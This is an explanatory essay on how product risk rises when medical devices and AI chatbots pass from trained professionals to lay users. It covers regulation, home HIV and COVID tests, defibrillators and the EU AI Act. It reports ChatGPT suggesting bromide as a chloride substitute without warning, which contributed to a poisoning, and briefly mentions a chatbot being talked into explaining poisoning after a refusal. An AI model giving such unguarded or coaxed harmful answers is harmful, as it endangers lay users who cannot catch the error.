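# How risk changes when capable AI moves from expert operators to untrained public users

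## What changes when the operator is no longer an expert?

Whether a product is safe depends partly on who operates it. In a hospital, trained staff decide whose blood sugar to measure, look after the equipment and question odd results. A patient with a meter at home does all of this alone or leaves it undone. Regulators of medical devices have for decades distinguished professional users, who have the training and usually the licence or job to do the task a product supports, from lay users, who have no formal training in the product's field. *Design Considerations for Devices Intended for Home Use* (2014), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for manufacturers, counts professionals as lay users if they lack the relevant training, however educated they are in other fields, so a tax lawyer would be a lay user of a medical device.

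General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots, which answer typed questions on almost any subject, are open to both professionals and the public. ECRI, a US patient-safety non-profit, ranked chatbot misuse as the top health technology hazard of 2026. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* cites an analysis by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which found that more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information. ECRI adds that no regulator treats these chatbots as medical devices and that nobody has validated them for healthcare.

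### What the expert does for safety

The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) breaks the use of a hand-held glucose meter into seven tasks: inserting a test strip, lancing a finger, applying the blood, waiting for the result, reading it, interpreting it and deciding what to do next. The meter tests the blood during the wait, and everything else depends on the user. Somebody also had to judge that this patient needed this test, and somebody should be told if the meter misreads, but the list includes neither job.

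*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report in a medical journal, describes a 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride). He found only advice on reducing sodium and decided to remove the chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Experts became involved only when he arrived at an emergency department, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromism, a form of poisoning that can cause psychosis, and spent three weeks in hospital before he recovered.

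An expert would first have decided whether the tool, or the question, suited the case. When the physicians later asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the reply again included bromide. It noted that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning or question about why the user wanted to know. The physicians presumed a medical professional would have asked. Bromide can replace chloride, probably in uses such as cleaning, but the man was thinking about food, which made the answer dangerous.

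Manufacturers manage risk by following a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). The standard does not cover this first judgement, the decision to use a device on a particular patient, and ISO remarks that only a qualified practitioner can make some of these decisions. A manufacturer can therefore follow the standard and still rely on a judgement that nobody in the patient's home can make. Lay users make it anyway, sometimes with the help of the tool itself. In a Pew Research Center survey, 15% of US adults said one reason they use chatbots is for help deciding whether to see a doctor.

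A lay user may also not know which facts to type, and a chatbot often has little else to go on. On arrival, the man reported no medicines or supplements, so his account left out the most important fact. To learn more, the physicians ordered blood tests, consulted poison specialists and went back to him as he improved.

The hospital's laboratory equipment then also gave a misleading result. It showed chloride at 126 mmol/L, against a normal range of 98 to 108, because the common electrode test registers high levels of bromide as chloride. The physicians saw that the figure did not fit a normal sodium level and a negative anion gap (a calculated balance of charged particles in the blood). They suspected a false reading and traced it to bromide, which a dedicated test measured at 1,700 mg/L, against an upper reference limit of 7.3. The man had acted on a misleading output for three months, but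 the physicians recognised theirs because they knew what the related values should be.

Lay users usually lack such neighbouring numbers, and often ask the question because they lack them. When ECRI asked a chatbot whether a return electrode for electrosurgery could go over a patient's shoulder blade, the chatbot wrongly approved the placement, which risks burning the patient. The reply sounded expert, but ECRI's specialists could see the mistake. Lay users' confidence in their own judgement does not make up for lacking this knowledge. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, found that most people who use AI or social media for health information trust their own ability to tell true from false, and suggests that this may be why few of them check.

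The user also has to act on the output correctly, which is a separate skill. Someone with a correct glucose reading can still take the wrong dose of insulin. In a hospital, a pharmacist or nurse often checks a decision before it affects the patient, but at home there may be nobody to do this. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media for health* reports that in KFF's March 2026 poll, about 42% of people who had used AI for advice on physical health never followed up with a professional. Some of them will have asked about a mild cold and needed no follow-up, so the figure measures how many people went without a second check, not how much harm resulted.

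Reporting comes closest to disappearing. Device makers in the United States must tell the FDA when a product may have caused a death or serious injury, but only once they learn of it. Hospitals have staff and procedures for passing such news on. The International Electrotechnical Commission uses the term "responsible organization" for whoever is accountable for a device's use and upkeep, and its *Medical devices* (2015) notes that at home this can be the same person as the patient and the user. The European Commission's *Article 3*, on definitions in the EU's AI Act, similarly leaves out private users. It defines a "deployer" as a person or body using an AI system under its authority, except in a personal non-professional activity. The bromide case became public because the man reached a hospital whose physicians wrote it up, and even they never obtained his conversation with ChatGPT.

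### Wider users, settings and purposes

Public release also changes who the users are. Professional users resemble one another because schools and employers have selected and trained them. The FDA asks manufacturers to expect lay users to vary widely in eyesight, dexterity, memory, literacy and willingness to learn, and to allow for the anxiety of someone who has just received a diagnosis or is caring for a relative. The problem is harder when a product is meant for people whose condition impairs their ability to operate it. The man in the case report was similarly impaired, because by the time his symptoms could have warned him of bromide poisoning, the poisoning had made him suspect his neighbour.

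Lay users also operate technology in a wider range of settings. The FDA defines a professional healthcare facility (clinical laboratories aside) as a place where medically trained people are continually available to oversee or administer devices. A home may have noise, poor light or pets, and often has no trained person on hand to help. A glucose meter still has a fixed purpose there, but a general-purpose chatbot does not. The same person may ask it about a rash, a lease and a wiring fault within an hour, without expertise in any of them.

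### Hazard, harm and risk

ISO defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. In the bromide case, the hazard is an answer that lists bromide as a substitute for chloride without a warning, the hazardous situation begins when somebody planning a diet reads it, and the harm is the poisoning. A chemist who reads the same answer is exposed to the same hazard but most likely comes to no harm.

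Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, as in the AI Act's definition. A chatbot that often misstates how long a cold lasts and one that very rarely recommends a fatal dose of a heart drug may each present a risk, and comparing them requires both probability and severity. The FDA considers the probability of user errors so difficult to determine that it advises manufacturers to go by severity when deciding which errors to design out.

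Three more terms distinguish the ways people use a product. The boundaries between them determine which mistakes the maker is responsible for.

- **Use error** is an action or omission that differs from what the maker expected, leads to a result the user did not expect, and did or could cause harm. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot for a child's dose of a medicine and enters the weight in pounds where the program expects kilograms. The dose comes out about 2.2 times too high. Users may never notice such an error, as the IEC points out.
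- **Abnormal use** is deliberate reckless use, violation or sabotage that interface design cannot reasonably prevent. An example is a person who poses as a toxicologist and rewords a refused request until a chatbot explains how to poison somebody.
- **Reasonably foreseeable misuse** is use that the maker did not intend but that readily predictable human behaviour can bring about. Asking a chatbot for a diagnosis is the obvious AI example. When a reporter for Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* contacted OpenAI about the bromide case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's service terms, under which its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. With 40 million people a day asking ChatGPT about health, such use is plainly foreseeable.

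These categories overlap. ISO allows foreseeable misuse to be intentional or unintentional and applies the term to both lay and professional users. The FDA includes use by people the maker never meant the product for, if their use of it was foreseeable. That covers a member of the public who gets hold of a tool built for experts. The IEC counts conscious disregard of safety information as a violation of normal use, but it first requires the maker to establish that the intended users can perceive and understand the information. A maker therefore cannot call this person's use abnormal just because it broke the terms, if the person never saw them.

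Neither the FDA nor the IEC counts a device's own failure as a use error, so a wrong answer to a clear question is not one. The user's part begins after the AI has answered. If the user fails to catch the error, it fits the FDA's category of hazards that arise from use and device failure together.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of uses, and professionals catch 80% of its errors while the public catches 20%. Multiplying the error rate by the share of errors missed gives the share of uses that end in an uncaught error, which is 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% for professionals and 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% for the public. Suppose also that professionals use the tool 10,000 times and the public uses it 10 million times.

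| Invented figures | Professional release | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Errors by the tool (5%) | 500 | 500,000 |
| Share of errors the users catch | 80% | 20% |
| Uncaught errors | 100 | 400,000 |
| Uncaught errors as a share of uses | 1% | 4% |

Public release produces 4,000 times as many uncaught errors as professional use. Lay users' lower skill accounts for a factor of four, and the larger number of uses accounts for a factor of 1,000. These two causes call for different remedies. If the maker somehow taught the public to catch errors as well as professionals do, 100,000 uncaught errors would remain. If the maker instead cut the tool's error rate to 1.25%, lay users would miss errors in 1% of uses, the same rate as professionals. To bring the public total down to the professionals' total of 100, the tool could err only about once in 80,000 uses.

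Scale also changes what people can observe before a public release. Suppose one in 10,000 uncaught errors causes a death. The expected number of deaths is then 0.01 for the professional release and 40 for the public release. The professional release would very probably cause no deaths, so a clean record among experts is weak evidence about rare and severe harm among the public, even if the tool has not changed.

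The example probably understates the uncaught errors from public release, because it holds the tool's error rate at 5% for both groups. Lay users also choose less suitable cases and supply worse inputs. If that doubled the tool's error rate for them, uncaught errors would double to 800,000. Researchers have measured the drop in performance with lay users for several devices, and its size varies. Many uncaught errors will cause no harm.

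### The person with no expert to ask

Scale multiplies benefits as well. In the invented example, the public also receives 9.5 million correct answers. Comparing the public with professionals does little to show whether these people are better or worse off than before, because many of them would never have had a professional's help. The better comparison is with what they would otherwise have done.

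Some people turn to AI for health advice because they have trouble getting professional care. KFF's March poll of 1,343 US adults (SSRS, *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*) found that 32% turn to AI for health information and advice. Among these users, 19% said the cost of seeing a professional was a major reason, and 18% said the same of not having a regular doctor or being able to get an appointment. Lack of access was cited by 38% of users under 30, and cost by 32% of users with incomes below $40,000 a year. *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (The Star, 2026) reports that Gallup asked about a broader set of reasons and found that about four in ten wanted help outside business hours, and roughly two in ten had felt ignored or dismissed by a provider.

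In the invented example, suppose that without the tool, people with no professional to ask would make an uncaught error in 10% of cases, and people who have one would do so in 1%. If everyone switches to the tool, with its 4% rate, the first group's error rate falls by six percentage points and the second's rises by three. Total errors then fall if more than a third of users had no professional to ask, and rise if fewer did. (This treats all errors as equally serious, which they are not.) The polls do not measure that fraction, because someone who has a doctor may still want an answer at midnight.

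An average like this can hide cases in which the user would have done as well or better without the tool. The man in the case report might have kept eating salt if he had asked nobody, and his physicians thought it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have suggested sodium bromide to him. However, he used a version of ChatGPT that newer models have long since replaced, and one case is not enough to tell how often this happens.

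## How much does performance fall when untrained people use the same device?

Some medical products exist in nearly the same form for professionals and the public, so researchers can measure how much a trained operator improves the results. Rapid infection tests are especially useful for this comparison because a laboratory can separately establish who was infected. Researchers describe a test's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of infected people it correctly identifies, and its specificity, the share of uninfected people it correctly clears.

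### The OraQuick home HIV test

OraQuick detects HIV antibodies in fluid from the mouth. The user swabs the upper and lower gums, puts the swab in a vial of solution and reads the result 20 to 40 minutes later. Clinics were already using a professional version when its maker, OraSure, applied to the FDA to sell the test over the counter. In *The Next Step for HIV Home Testing*, Malone describes the home kit as nearly identical to the professional one, but with added step-by-step instructions, two information booklets and a telephone line.

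OraSure's final trial enrolled 5,798 people, at 17 sites where HIV was common and three where it was rare. According to STI Quarterly's *First rapid over-the-counter home HIV test given OK* (2012), researchers took blood for a laboratory test at the first visit and offered participants the kit at the second. Participants could decline it, as a shopper might after reading the box. Those who accepted took it home and tested themselves with nobody watching.

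The table compares the results with those of the professional version. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show how much chance alone could have affected each estimate.

| | Professional version | Home trial |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99.3% (98.4 to 99.7) | 92.98% (86.64 to 96.92) |
| Missed infections per 1,000 infected users | 7 (3 to 16) | 70 (31 to 134) |
| Specificity | 99.8% (99.6 to 99.9) | 99.98% (99.90 to 100) |
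| False alarms per 1,000 uninfected users | 2 (1 to 4) | 0.2 (0 to 1) |

Missed infections were ten times as common in the home trial, but false alarms were rarer. This is probably because the most likely mistakes, such as collecting too little fluid or overlooking a faint line, turn a positive result into a negative one and seldom the reverse. The estimate of 70 missed infections per 1,000 infected users is based on only eight missed infections, which at 92.98% sensitivity implies 114 infected participants. FDA's *Information regarding the OraQuick In-Home HIV Test* now gives the public a slightly higher rate of one missed infection for every 12 infected users, or 83 per 1,000.

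Lay use may not explain the whole difference. OraSure could not establish why the eight tests failed. Horn (2012), in *Orasure In-Home HIV Test Gets Unanimous Approval Recommendation*, suggests that human error contributed and that some people tested too soon after infection to have enough antibodies. A professional would have missed those infections too. The figures for professional use also come from separate studies with different participants.

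Ng, Chow and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and User-Acceptability of HIV Self-Testing*, avoided that last problem. They had 994 people in Singapore test themselves with OraQuick, using only visual instructions, before a health worker tested the same people with the same product. *Exploring the diagnostic accuracy of an HIV self-test* reports a sensitivity of 97.4% for these self-tests, which means they missed 26 of every 1,000 infections. However, the researchers replaced the maker's leaflet with their own 11-step guide, and health workers read the results, so the figure mostly reflects how well people carried out the test.

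*Feasibility and robustness of an oral HIV self-test in a rural community*, a South African study, reports that untrained users correctly read 101 of 102 positive tests, a sensitivity of 99%. The performance gap appears to close completely only because this calculation leaves out 11 other infected participants who reported no clear result, usually because they were unsure what they saw. Counting them, 101 of 113 infected people, or 89%, learned that they had tested positive. Excluding unusable results can therefore make a home test look better than it is for the people who buy it.

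### Why the advisory committee still voted in favour

The FDA brought OraQuick before its Blood Products Advisory Committee in May 2012. The committee had earlier recommended that the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity be at least 95%, but in the home trial it was only 86.64%. All 17 members still agreed that the trial gave reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and that the benefits outweighed the risk of false results.

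They were comparing the home test with no test at all. At the time, about 240,000 of the 1.2 million Americans with HIV did not know they had it, according to the Associated Press' *FDA reviews first rapid, take-home test for HIV* (2012). The FDA's model predicted that 2.8 million people would use the kit in its first year. The kit would find 45,000 infections that existing testing would miss, and would wrongly reassure about 3,800 infected people, or about 7,000 if its sensitivity were at the bottom of its estimated range. Steven Pipe, a member of the committee, told the meeting that any reduction in the number of undiagnosed people would outweigh the risks. In the trial, 41% of the people who learned that they were infected said they had never taken an HIV test.

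The home test's effect on the number of infections diagnosed depends on who buys it. Roughly, it loses 63 diagnoses for every 1,000 infected users who would otherwise have had a professional test, and gains 930 for every 1,000 who would not have been tested. It therefore finds more infections overall unless more than about 94% of its infected users would otherwise have had a professional test.

This count leaves out what people do after a false negative. Someone who wrongly believes they are uninfected may delay treatment or take fewer precautions with partners than they would have with no result. Arleen Pinkos, an FDA reviewer, warned the committee that users take shortcuts, few read the labelling and many do not understand false results. The FDA approved the test that summer for people aged 17 and over, and FDA's *OraQuick HIV Self-Test* now gives the minimum age as 14.

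### Removing a skilled step from the INSTI test

In October 2025 the FDA approved INSTI, a home HIV test that uses blood from a fingertip. Its maker, bioLytical Laboratories, adapted it from a professional test that has a sensitivity of 99.8% when trained people use it. *Finger-Stick Whole Blood HIV-1/-2 Home-Use Tests Are More Sensitive* had earlier ruled INSTI out for home use on the grounds that it needs 50 microlitres of blood, too much for an untrained person to collect.

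The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) describes how the company changed the professional version for home sale. It removed the pipette that operators had to use to transfer the blood, so home users let a drop fall straight from the finger into the first bottle. The company also wrote illustrated instructions that show common mistakes as well as correct steps, made a training video and opened a telephone helpline. It reformulated the solution in the first bottle only because an ingredient had become unavailable. The user still has to prick a finger, produce the full 50 microlitres of blood, pour three solutions in the right order and read the dots that appear.

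In the main US study, 1,593 people of unknown HIV status tested themselves while an observer noted errors without helping. A trained operator then tested each of them with the professional version. The two tests agreed for all 1,544 people with a valid result on both, of whom 23 were positive and 1,521 negative. Another 122 people tested themselves unobserved in a room at a clinic, and all 117 valid results again matched.

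The perfect agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because only 23 participants were infected. The 95% confidence interval runs from 85.69% to 100%, which is compatible with up to 143 missed infections per 1,000. Its lower end is slightly worse than OraQuick's. The FDA therefore also considered studies from Canada, Congo and South Africa, in which lay users identified 112 of 117 infected people, or 95.73%. That rate would mean 43 missed infections per 1,000, compared with two for trained operators in the original US studies. In two of the five missed cases, the observer saw a positive result that the participant had recorded as negative.

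Users also have to read the result correctly. When researchers showed 495 of the US participants specially prepared INSTI devices, 94.9% read a clear positive correctly and 90.0% a weak positive. People may do worse without supervision. *Exploring the diagnostic accuracy of an HIV self-test* cites an earlier study of unsupervised HIV self-testing in which fewer than 25% of participants carried out the test correctly and only 26.7% of those with a faint positive recognised it.

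The FDA's summary also describes a study of the professional version in which the operators worked at clinics but had no laboratory experience. They correctly identified all 517 infected people they tested. The three sites in the study tested 1,388 people in total, so each operator probably had a lot of practice. Most home users perform the test once, on themselves, perhaps while anxious about the result. The gap between professionals and the public may therefore be due partly to practice and a calm setting rather than formal education.

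### COVID-19 tests in three sets of hands

In 2020 the UK government looked for a rapid COVID-19 test that it could offer to the whole population. Peto (2021), in *COVID-19*, reports how one candidate, the Innova test, performed with three groups of operators. The Innova test detects viral protein on a swab. A laboratory PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material, established who was infected.

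| Operator | Preparation | Infections detected | Sensitivity | Missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory scientists | Several hundred earlier tests | 156 of 198 | 78.8% | 212 |
| Trained health workers | Hands-on training | 156 of 223 | 70.0% | 300 |
| Members of the public | Read a protocol just beforehand | 214 of 372 | 57.5% | 425 |

The public missed twice as many infections as the scientists, but skill mattered more for some patients than others. When a sample contained more than 100,000 copies of viral genetic material per millilitre, scientists detected 95% of infections and health workers detected 94%. Between 10,000 and 100,000 copies, scientists detected 25 of 32 infections and health workers detected 19 of 38. Technique seems to matter most near the limit of what a test can detect, where a slightly poor sample or a faint line can change the result.

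The three groups also tested different people in different places, so differences between operators may not explain the whole gap. Later studies mostly found a smaller gap. Futschik, Johnson and colleagues (2024) analysed 15,418 people at UK testing sites, where some people tested themselves and trained testers tested the others. They found no statistically significant difference in sensitivity between the two approaches. However, self-testing with Innova detected only 50% of infections in these studies. Trained testers detected about the same share, and both results were well below the 78.8% that the laboratory scientists had achieved with other patients.

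Katzenschlager, Brümmer and colleagues (2023) combined 43 studies from several countries in *Comparing SARS-CoV-2 antigen-detection rapid diagnostic tests*. Agreement with professional testing was high, with a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In 31 of the studies, though, participants only took their own swab, which may be the easier part, and a professional did the rest. In one UK study, *A prospective diagnostic evaluation of accuracy of self-taken and healthcare worker-taken swabs*, self-taken swabs had a higher sensitivity than those taken by healthcare workers, 90.5% against 78.3%.

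How well untrained people perform also depends on the instructions they get. *Adequacy of Serial Self-performed SARS-CoV-2 Rapid Antigen Detection Testing* describes 278 people who tested themselves. Those who used the manufacturer's instructions interpreted results poorly, and those who used a redesigned quick guide did significantly better. The 21-point gap in the UK evaluation is therefore probably near the high end for such tests, and some of it is due to how little preparation the public received.

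### Defibrillators that make the expert's decision

A defibrillator delivers an electric shock to a patient whose heart has stopped pumping because of a chaotic rhythm. It takes training to recognise that rhythm, but an automated external defibrillator analyses it for the user and advises a shock only if one is appropriate. The user switches the device on, bares the patient's chest, attaches two adhesive pads and presses a button when told to.

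Researchers in Seattle compared how schoolchildren aged 11 and 12 and ambulance professionals used a defibrillator in a simulated cardiac arrest. Clinica's *AEDs (automated external defibrillators) found to be child friendly* reports that the children, who had one minute of instruction, took an average of 90 seconds to deliver a shock, compared with 67 seconds for the professionals. All 15 children and all 22 professionals placed the pads appropriately, according to Safelincs' *Defibrillator use by children*. The groups were small and the emergency wasn't real, but the extra 23 seconds is short compared with the usual wait for an ambulance.

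Automating the decision does not make every defibrillator easy to use. In *Automated External Defibrillator Use by Untrained Bystanders*, Andre, Jorgenson and colleagues (2004) sent 64 adults without defibrillator training, one at a time, into a room with a clothed manikin and one of four defibrillator models, with 16 adults per model. Some totals in the table are lower because the researchers could not time a few of the attempts.

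| Defibrillator | Both pads on bare skin | Shock delivered | Median time to shock | Pads too close together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philips HeartStart OnSite | 16 of 16 | 14 of 14 | 99 seconds | 1 of 16 |
| Zoll AED Plus | 8 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 210 seconds | 1 of 9 |
| Cardiac Science Powerheart | 9 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 132 seconds | 0 of 13 |
| Medtronic CRPlus | 16 of 16 | 14 of 14 | 93 seconds | 9 of 16 |

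Some users never opened the packet of pads, some left the plastic liner on, and some stuck the pads to the manikin's clothes. Philips paid for the study and employed three of its five authors, which is a reason to be cautious about its own product's score. But a competitor's model did equally well at delivering shocks, and the spread from 44% to 100% is too wide to dismiss. The users were similar, they had the same task, and all the devices made the expert's decision for them, so the design of the remaining steps must explain much of the difference.

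Professionals also make mistakes. Andre and colleagues cite a test in which doctors using hand-held paddles put 78% of the lower ones in the wrong place on a manikin. They also cite two years of experience at Chicago's airports, where people with no duty to act and no defibrillator training saved most of the cardiac arrest patients who survived. A randomised trial of public-access programmes reported higher survival where lay rescuers had defibrillators, but those rescuers had training, and the trial did not separate the effect of the training from that of the equipment.

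### What determines the size of the gap

The number of steps left to the user matters less than how difficult they are. Bystanders do well with a defibrillator because the device handles the step that required medical knowledge. INSTI's maker removed the pipette, but users still had to supply blood. Of the 42 invalid results in the main US study, 21 came from people who did not produce enough blood and 16 from people who smeared or scraped their finger on the bottle. The earlier doubts about whether users could produce 50 microlitres were partly right, although about 97% of participants managed it. Engineers generally prefer removing a hazard to warning people about it, but for the blood step the company could only improve its instructions. Nobody had independently tested the new instructions when the FDA approved the product, so the agency required annual reports on calls to the helpline.

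Feedback helps when it addresses the mistake the user is making. All four defibrillators gave spoken and pictorial instructions, yet users of two often failed to place the pads on bare skin. Local conditions can matter as much as the product. Of INSTI's 42 invalid results, 36 came from one clinical site, and in the UK evaluation the Innova test gave no valid result 16.8% of the time at one school, compared with 0.7% across three others. A site where the instructions or supervision are not working may therefore not be visible in an average across sites.

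The harm a mistake does also depends on whether the user can see it. INSTI has a control spot that turns blue only if it picks up antibodies present in everyone's blood. If the sample contains too little blood, the spot stays blank and the user knows to test again. Most mistakes in the US studies therefore produced no result instead of a wrong one. Even so, in the main study, one of the 24 people who tested positive on the professional version got an invalid result on the home version, and at home would have needed a second kit.

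BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test, has no control that checks whether the swab collected enough material, so a badly taken swab can look the same as a healthy person's. *Multidisciplinary assessment of the Abbott BinaxNOW SARS-CoV-2 point-of-care antigen test* reports a sensitivity of 57% with patients or their caregivers and 74% with trained staff, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Chatbots have a similar weakness that matters in trials with the public. They can answer a question that omits the crucial symptom as fluently as a complete one.

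People can appear to use a defibrillator successfully while making a mistake, as tests of the Medtronic model showed. All 14 users whom the researchers could time delivered a shock, at a median of 93 seconds, the fastest of the four models. But nine of the model's 16 users placed the pads so close together that much of the current might have bypassed the heart in a real patient.

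## How does the law separate professional products from products for the public?

US law normally requires a medical device to come with "adequate directions for use". eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use*, the online text of the federal rule, defines these as directions under which a layman can use the device safely and for its intended purposes. Directions can be inadequate if they omit or misstate the dose for people of different ages, how often or how long to use the device, or how to prepare it. They must also cover the device's common uses, except those that need a practitioner's supervision and that the maker advertises only to practitioners.

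### A practitioner in place of directions

For some devices, nobody can write directions that would let a layperson use them safely. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prescription devices* (2024) exempts a device from needing such directions if it is unsafe without a licensed practitioner's supervision, whether because of the harm it could do, how people use it, or other measures its use requires. The maker may then sell it only to practitioners or on their order, and must mark it "Rx only" or with an equivalent statement. The maker must still supply enough information for a practitioner to use it safely, but can leave out of the package whatever practitioners commonly know.

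A patient may still operate a prescription device alone at home. In that case, the maker keeps its exemption if a practitioner supplied or ordered the device and the labelling gives the practitioner's name, address and any directions in the order. Although the patient is a lay user, the practitioner has decided that this patient needs the device and has had the chance to explain it.

To sell the device over the counter, a maker must show that the reasons for requiring a practitioner no longer apply. Lay users must be able to tell whether the product is right for them, follow the steps, and arrange any follow-up, such as a confirmatory test. The maker usually needs a new FDA authorisation for the change. The two regulations set no minimum accuracy and list no required studies, so the evidence depends on the device. For INSTI, it came mainly from studies of people testing themselves.

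A product can meet the "safely" standard even if untrained users get less accurate results with it than professionals do. The FDA judged that OraQuick's benefits outweighed its lower sensitivity in the home trial. Because the standard leaves room for this judgement, it is hard for a maker to know in advance how large a performance gap the FDA will accept.

### Software that advises a professional

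Congress drew another line between professionals and the public in 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device. This is software that helps somebody make a decision about a patient's care. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, explains the four conditions. The software must meet all of them:

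- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so as not to rely primarily on them.

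Software that makes recommendations to patients or their caregivers is a device. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software identifies the class of over-the-counter allergy drug likely to suit a patient best and lists the available medicines. It is exempt because its maker offers it to professionals. If the maker offered the same function to patients, it would be a device, even though patients can buy the medicines themselves. In another FDA example, a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes is a device because its user is not a professional and the decision is urgent.

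The exemption depends on the professional being able to catch the software's errors. The FDA recommends that makers describe the data the software needs, how they developed and validated it, and what information is missing for the patient. In one example, software that ranks cancer drugs is exempt because it gives the professional the full reports of the studies behind the ranking and identifies the studies that best match the patient. Similar software for depression treatments is a device because it does neither. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, since a professional is unlikely to have time to check its output. The FDA warns that time pressure also increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

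A licence is only a rough sign that somebody can do this checking. The FDA's definition of a health care professional includes physicians, social workers and speech-language pathologists, but not a patient who has managed a rare disease for 20 years. The FDA partly makes up for this by asking makers to write for the particular professionals who will use the software. Congress could have used a test of knowledge instead, but makers can verify a licence much more easily.

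The January revisions relaxed the rules for professionals. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics thought some conditions in the FDA's 2022 guidance went beyond the statute and held back innovation. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) describes one change, which concerns software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. The FDA still considers such software a device, but does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy can cover a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours.

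The legal category did not change for patients. But the FDA does not always review products in that category before sale, because under older policies it also declines to enforce the device rules for some software it considers low-risk.

### The wellness boundary

Much of the health software that the public uses falls under a different policy. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), revised on 6 January, covers low-risk products that their makers offer only for general wellness. The FDA does not intend to examine whether these products are devices or, if they are, whether they comply with the rules on review before sale, labelling and reports of harm. It adds that falling under the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

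The maker's claims largely determine which products qualify. An app can claim to help people manage stress, but not to treat an anxiety disorder. It can also claim that tracking sleep and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety", because the benefit of such habits is widely accepted. The revised policy allows some products to estimate blood pressure, blood glucose and similar values with sensors that do not pierce the skin. The maker must have validated any values that resemble clinical ones, and the product must not guide treatment.

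A wellness product may suggest that a professional evaluation could help when a reading is out of range. It must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. These limits stop a wristband from passing as a diagnostic device, but they make its warnings vague. Many lay users, unlike a nurse, need help to interpret an unusual blood pressure reading.

The FDA's test for low risk is mostly about physical danger. A product fails if it pierces the skin, goes inside the body or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt somebody without specific controls. The FDA acknowledges that an app that records exercise may be inaccurate, but still treats it as low-risk when its maker claims nothing about disease. This approach suits a step counter but works less well for a program that gives advice, because wrong advice can be dangerous without any physical contact. The man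 with bromism poisoned himself by changing his diet, yet a diet program that claimed only to encourage healthy eating might well pass the test.

### Design rules for lay users in Europe

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation relies more on design requirements to make the distinction. It defines a lay person as an individual without formal education in a relevant field of healthcare or medical discipline, which is close to the FDA's idea of a lay user. A device intended for lay persons must perform properly given their skills, the means available to them, and the variation the maker can reasonably expect in their technique and surroundings.

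The maker must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk that users will mishandle the device or misread its results. The instructions must be easy for lay users to understand and apply, and must explain when to consult a professional. Where appropriate, the device must let users verify that it will work and warn them if it has not given a valid result. INSTI's control spot shows users whether their result is valid, although the EU regulates blood tests under a separate law with similar requirements.

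On both sides of the Atlantic, then, taking the professional away gives the maker of a device more to do.

### Duties without a holder in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers AI in every field and divides most of its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. Deployers use the system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that the term "deployer" still excludes private users after the July 2026 amendments.

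Most deployer duties concern high-risk systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or assists in robotic surgery. AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale also count as high-risk. Suppose a company sells such a device, a program that assesses photographs of moles, to both clinics and the public. The table shows each party's duties under the Act.

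| Task | When a clinic uses the program | When a person uses it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Use the program according to its instructions | Clinic | Nobody |
| Assign a competent, trained person to oversee it | Clinic | Nobody |
| Make sure that the inputs under the user's control are suitable | Clinic | Nobody |
| Suspend use and tell the provider if it seems dangerous | Clinic | Nobody |
| Manage risks, including those from foreseeable misuse | Provider | Provider |
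| Design the program so that people can oversee it | Provider | Provider |
| Monitor performance after release and report serious incidents | Provider | Provider |

The exclusion is sensible for consumers, since few people would want a regulator to fine somebody for photographing their own mole in poor light. But when there is no deployer, the Act does not transfer the deployer's duties to the provider, so nobody holds them when the product is used at home. Those duties are much the same as the work that experts do for safety.

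The provider's remaining duties only partly make up for this. The Act lets a provider build safeguards for human oversight into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. At home, users can rely only on the built-in safeguards. The Act even defines "instructions for use" as information for the deployer. The mole program's maker would still have to meet the Medical Device Regulation's requirements for lay use, and the AI Act leaves other consumer protection and product safety laws in place. But high-risk systems outside medicine may not be subject to comparable rules for lay users.

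The gap is also narrower when the consumer deals with another organisation instead of the provider. A bank that uses an AI system to decide on loans is a deployer, even though the applicant is a private individual. Consumers have the least protection of this kind when they get a system directly from its provider and use it themselves.

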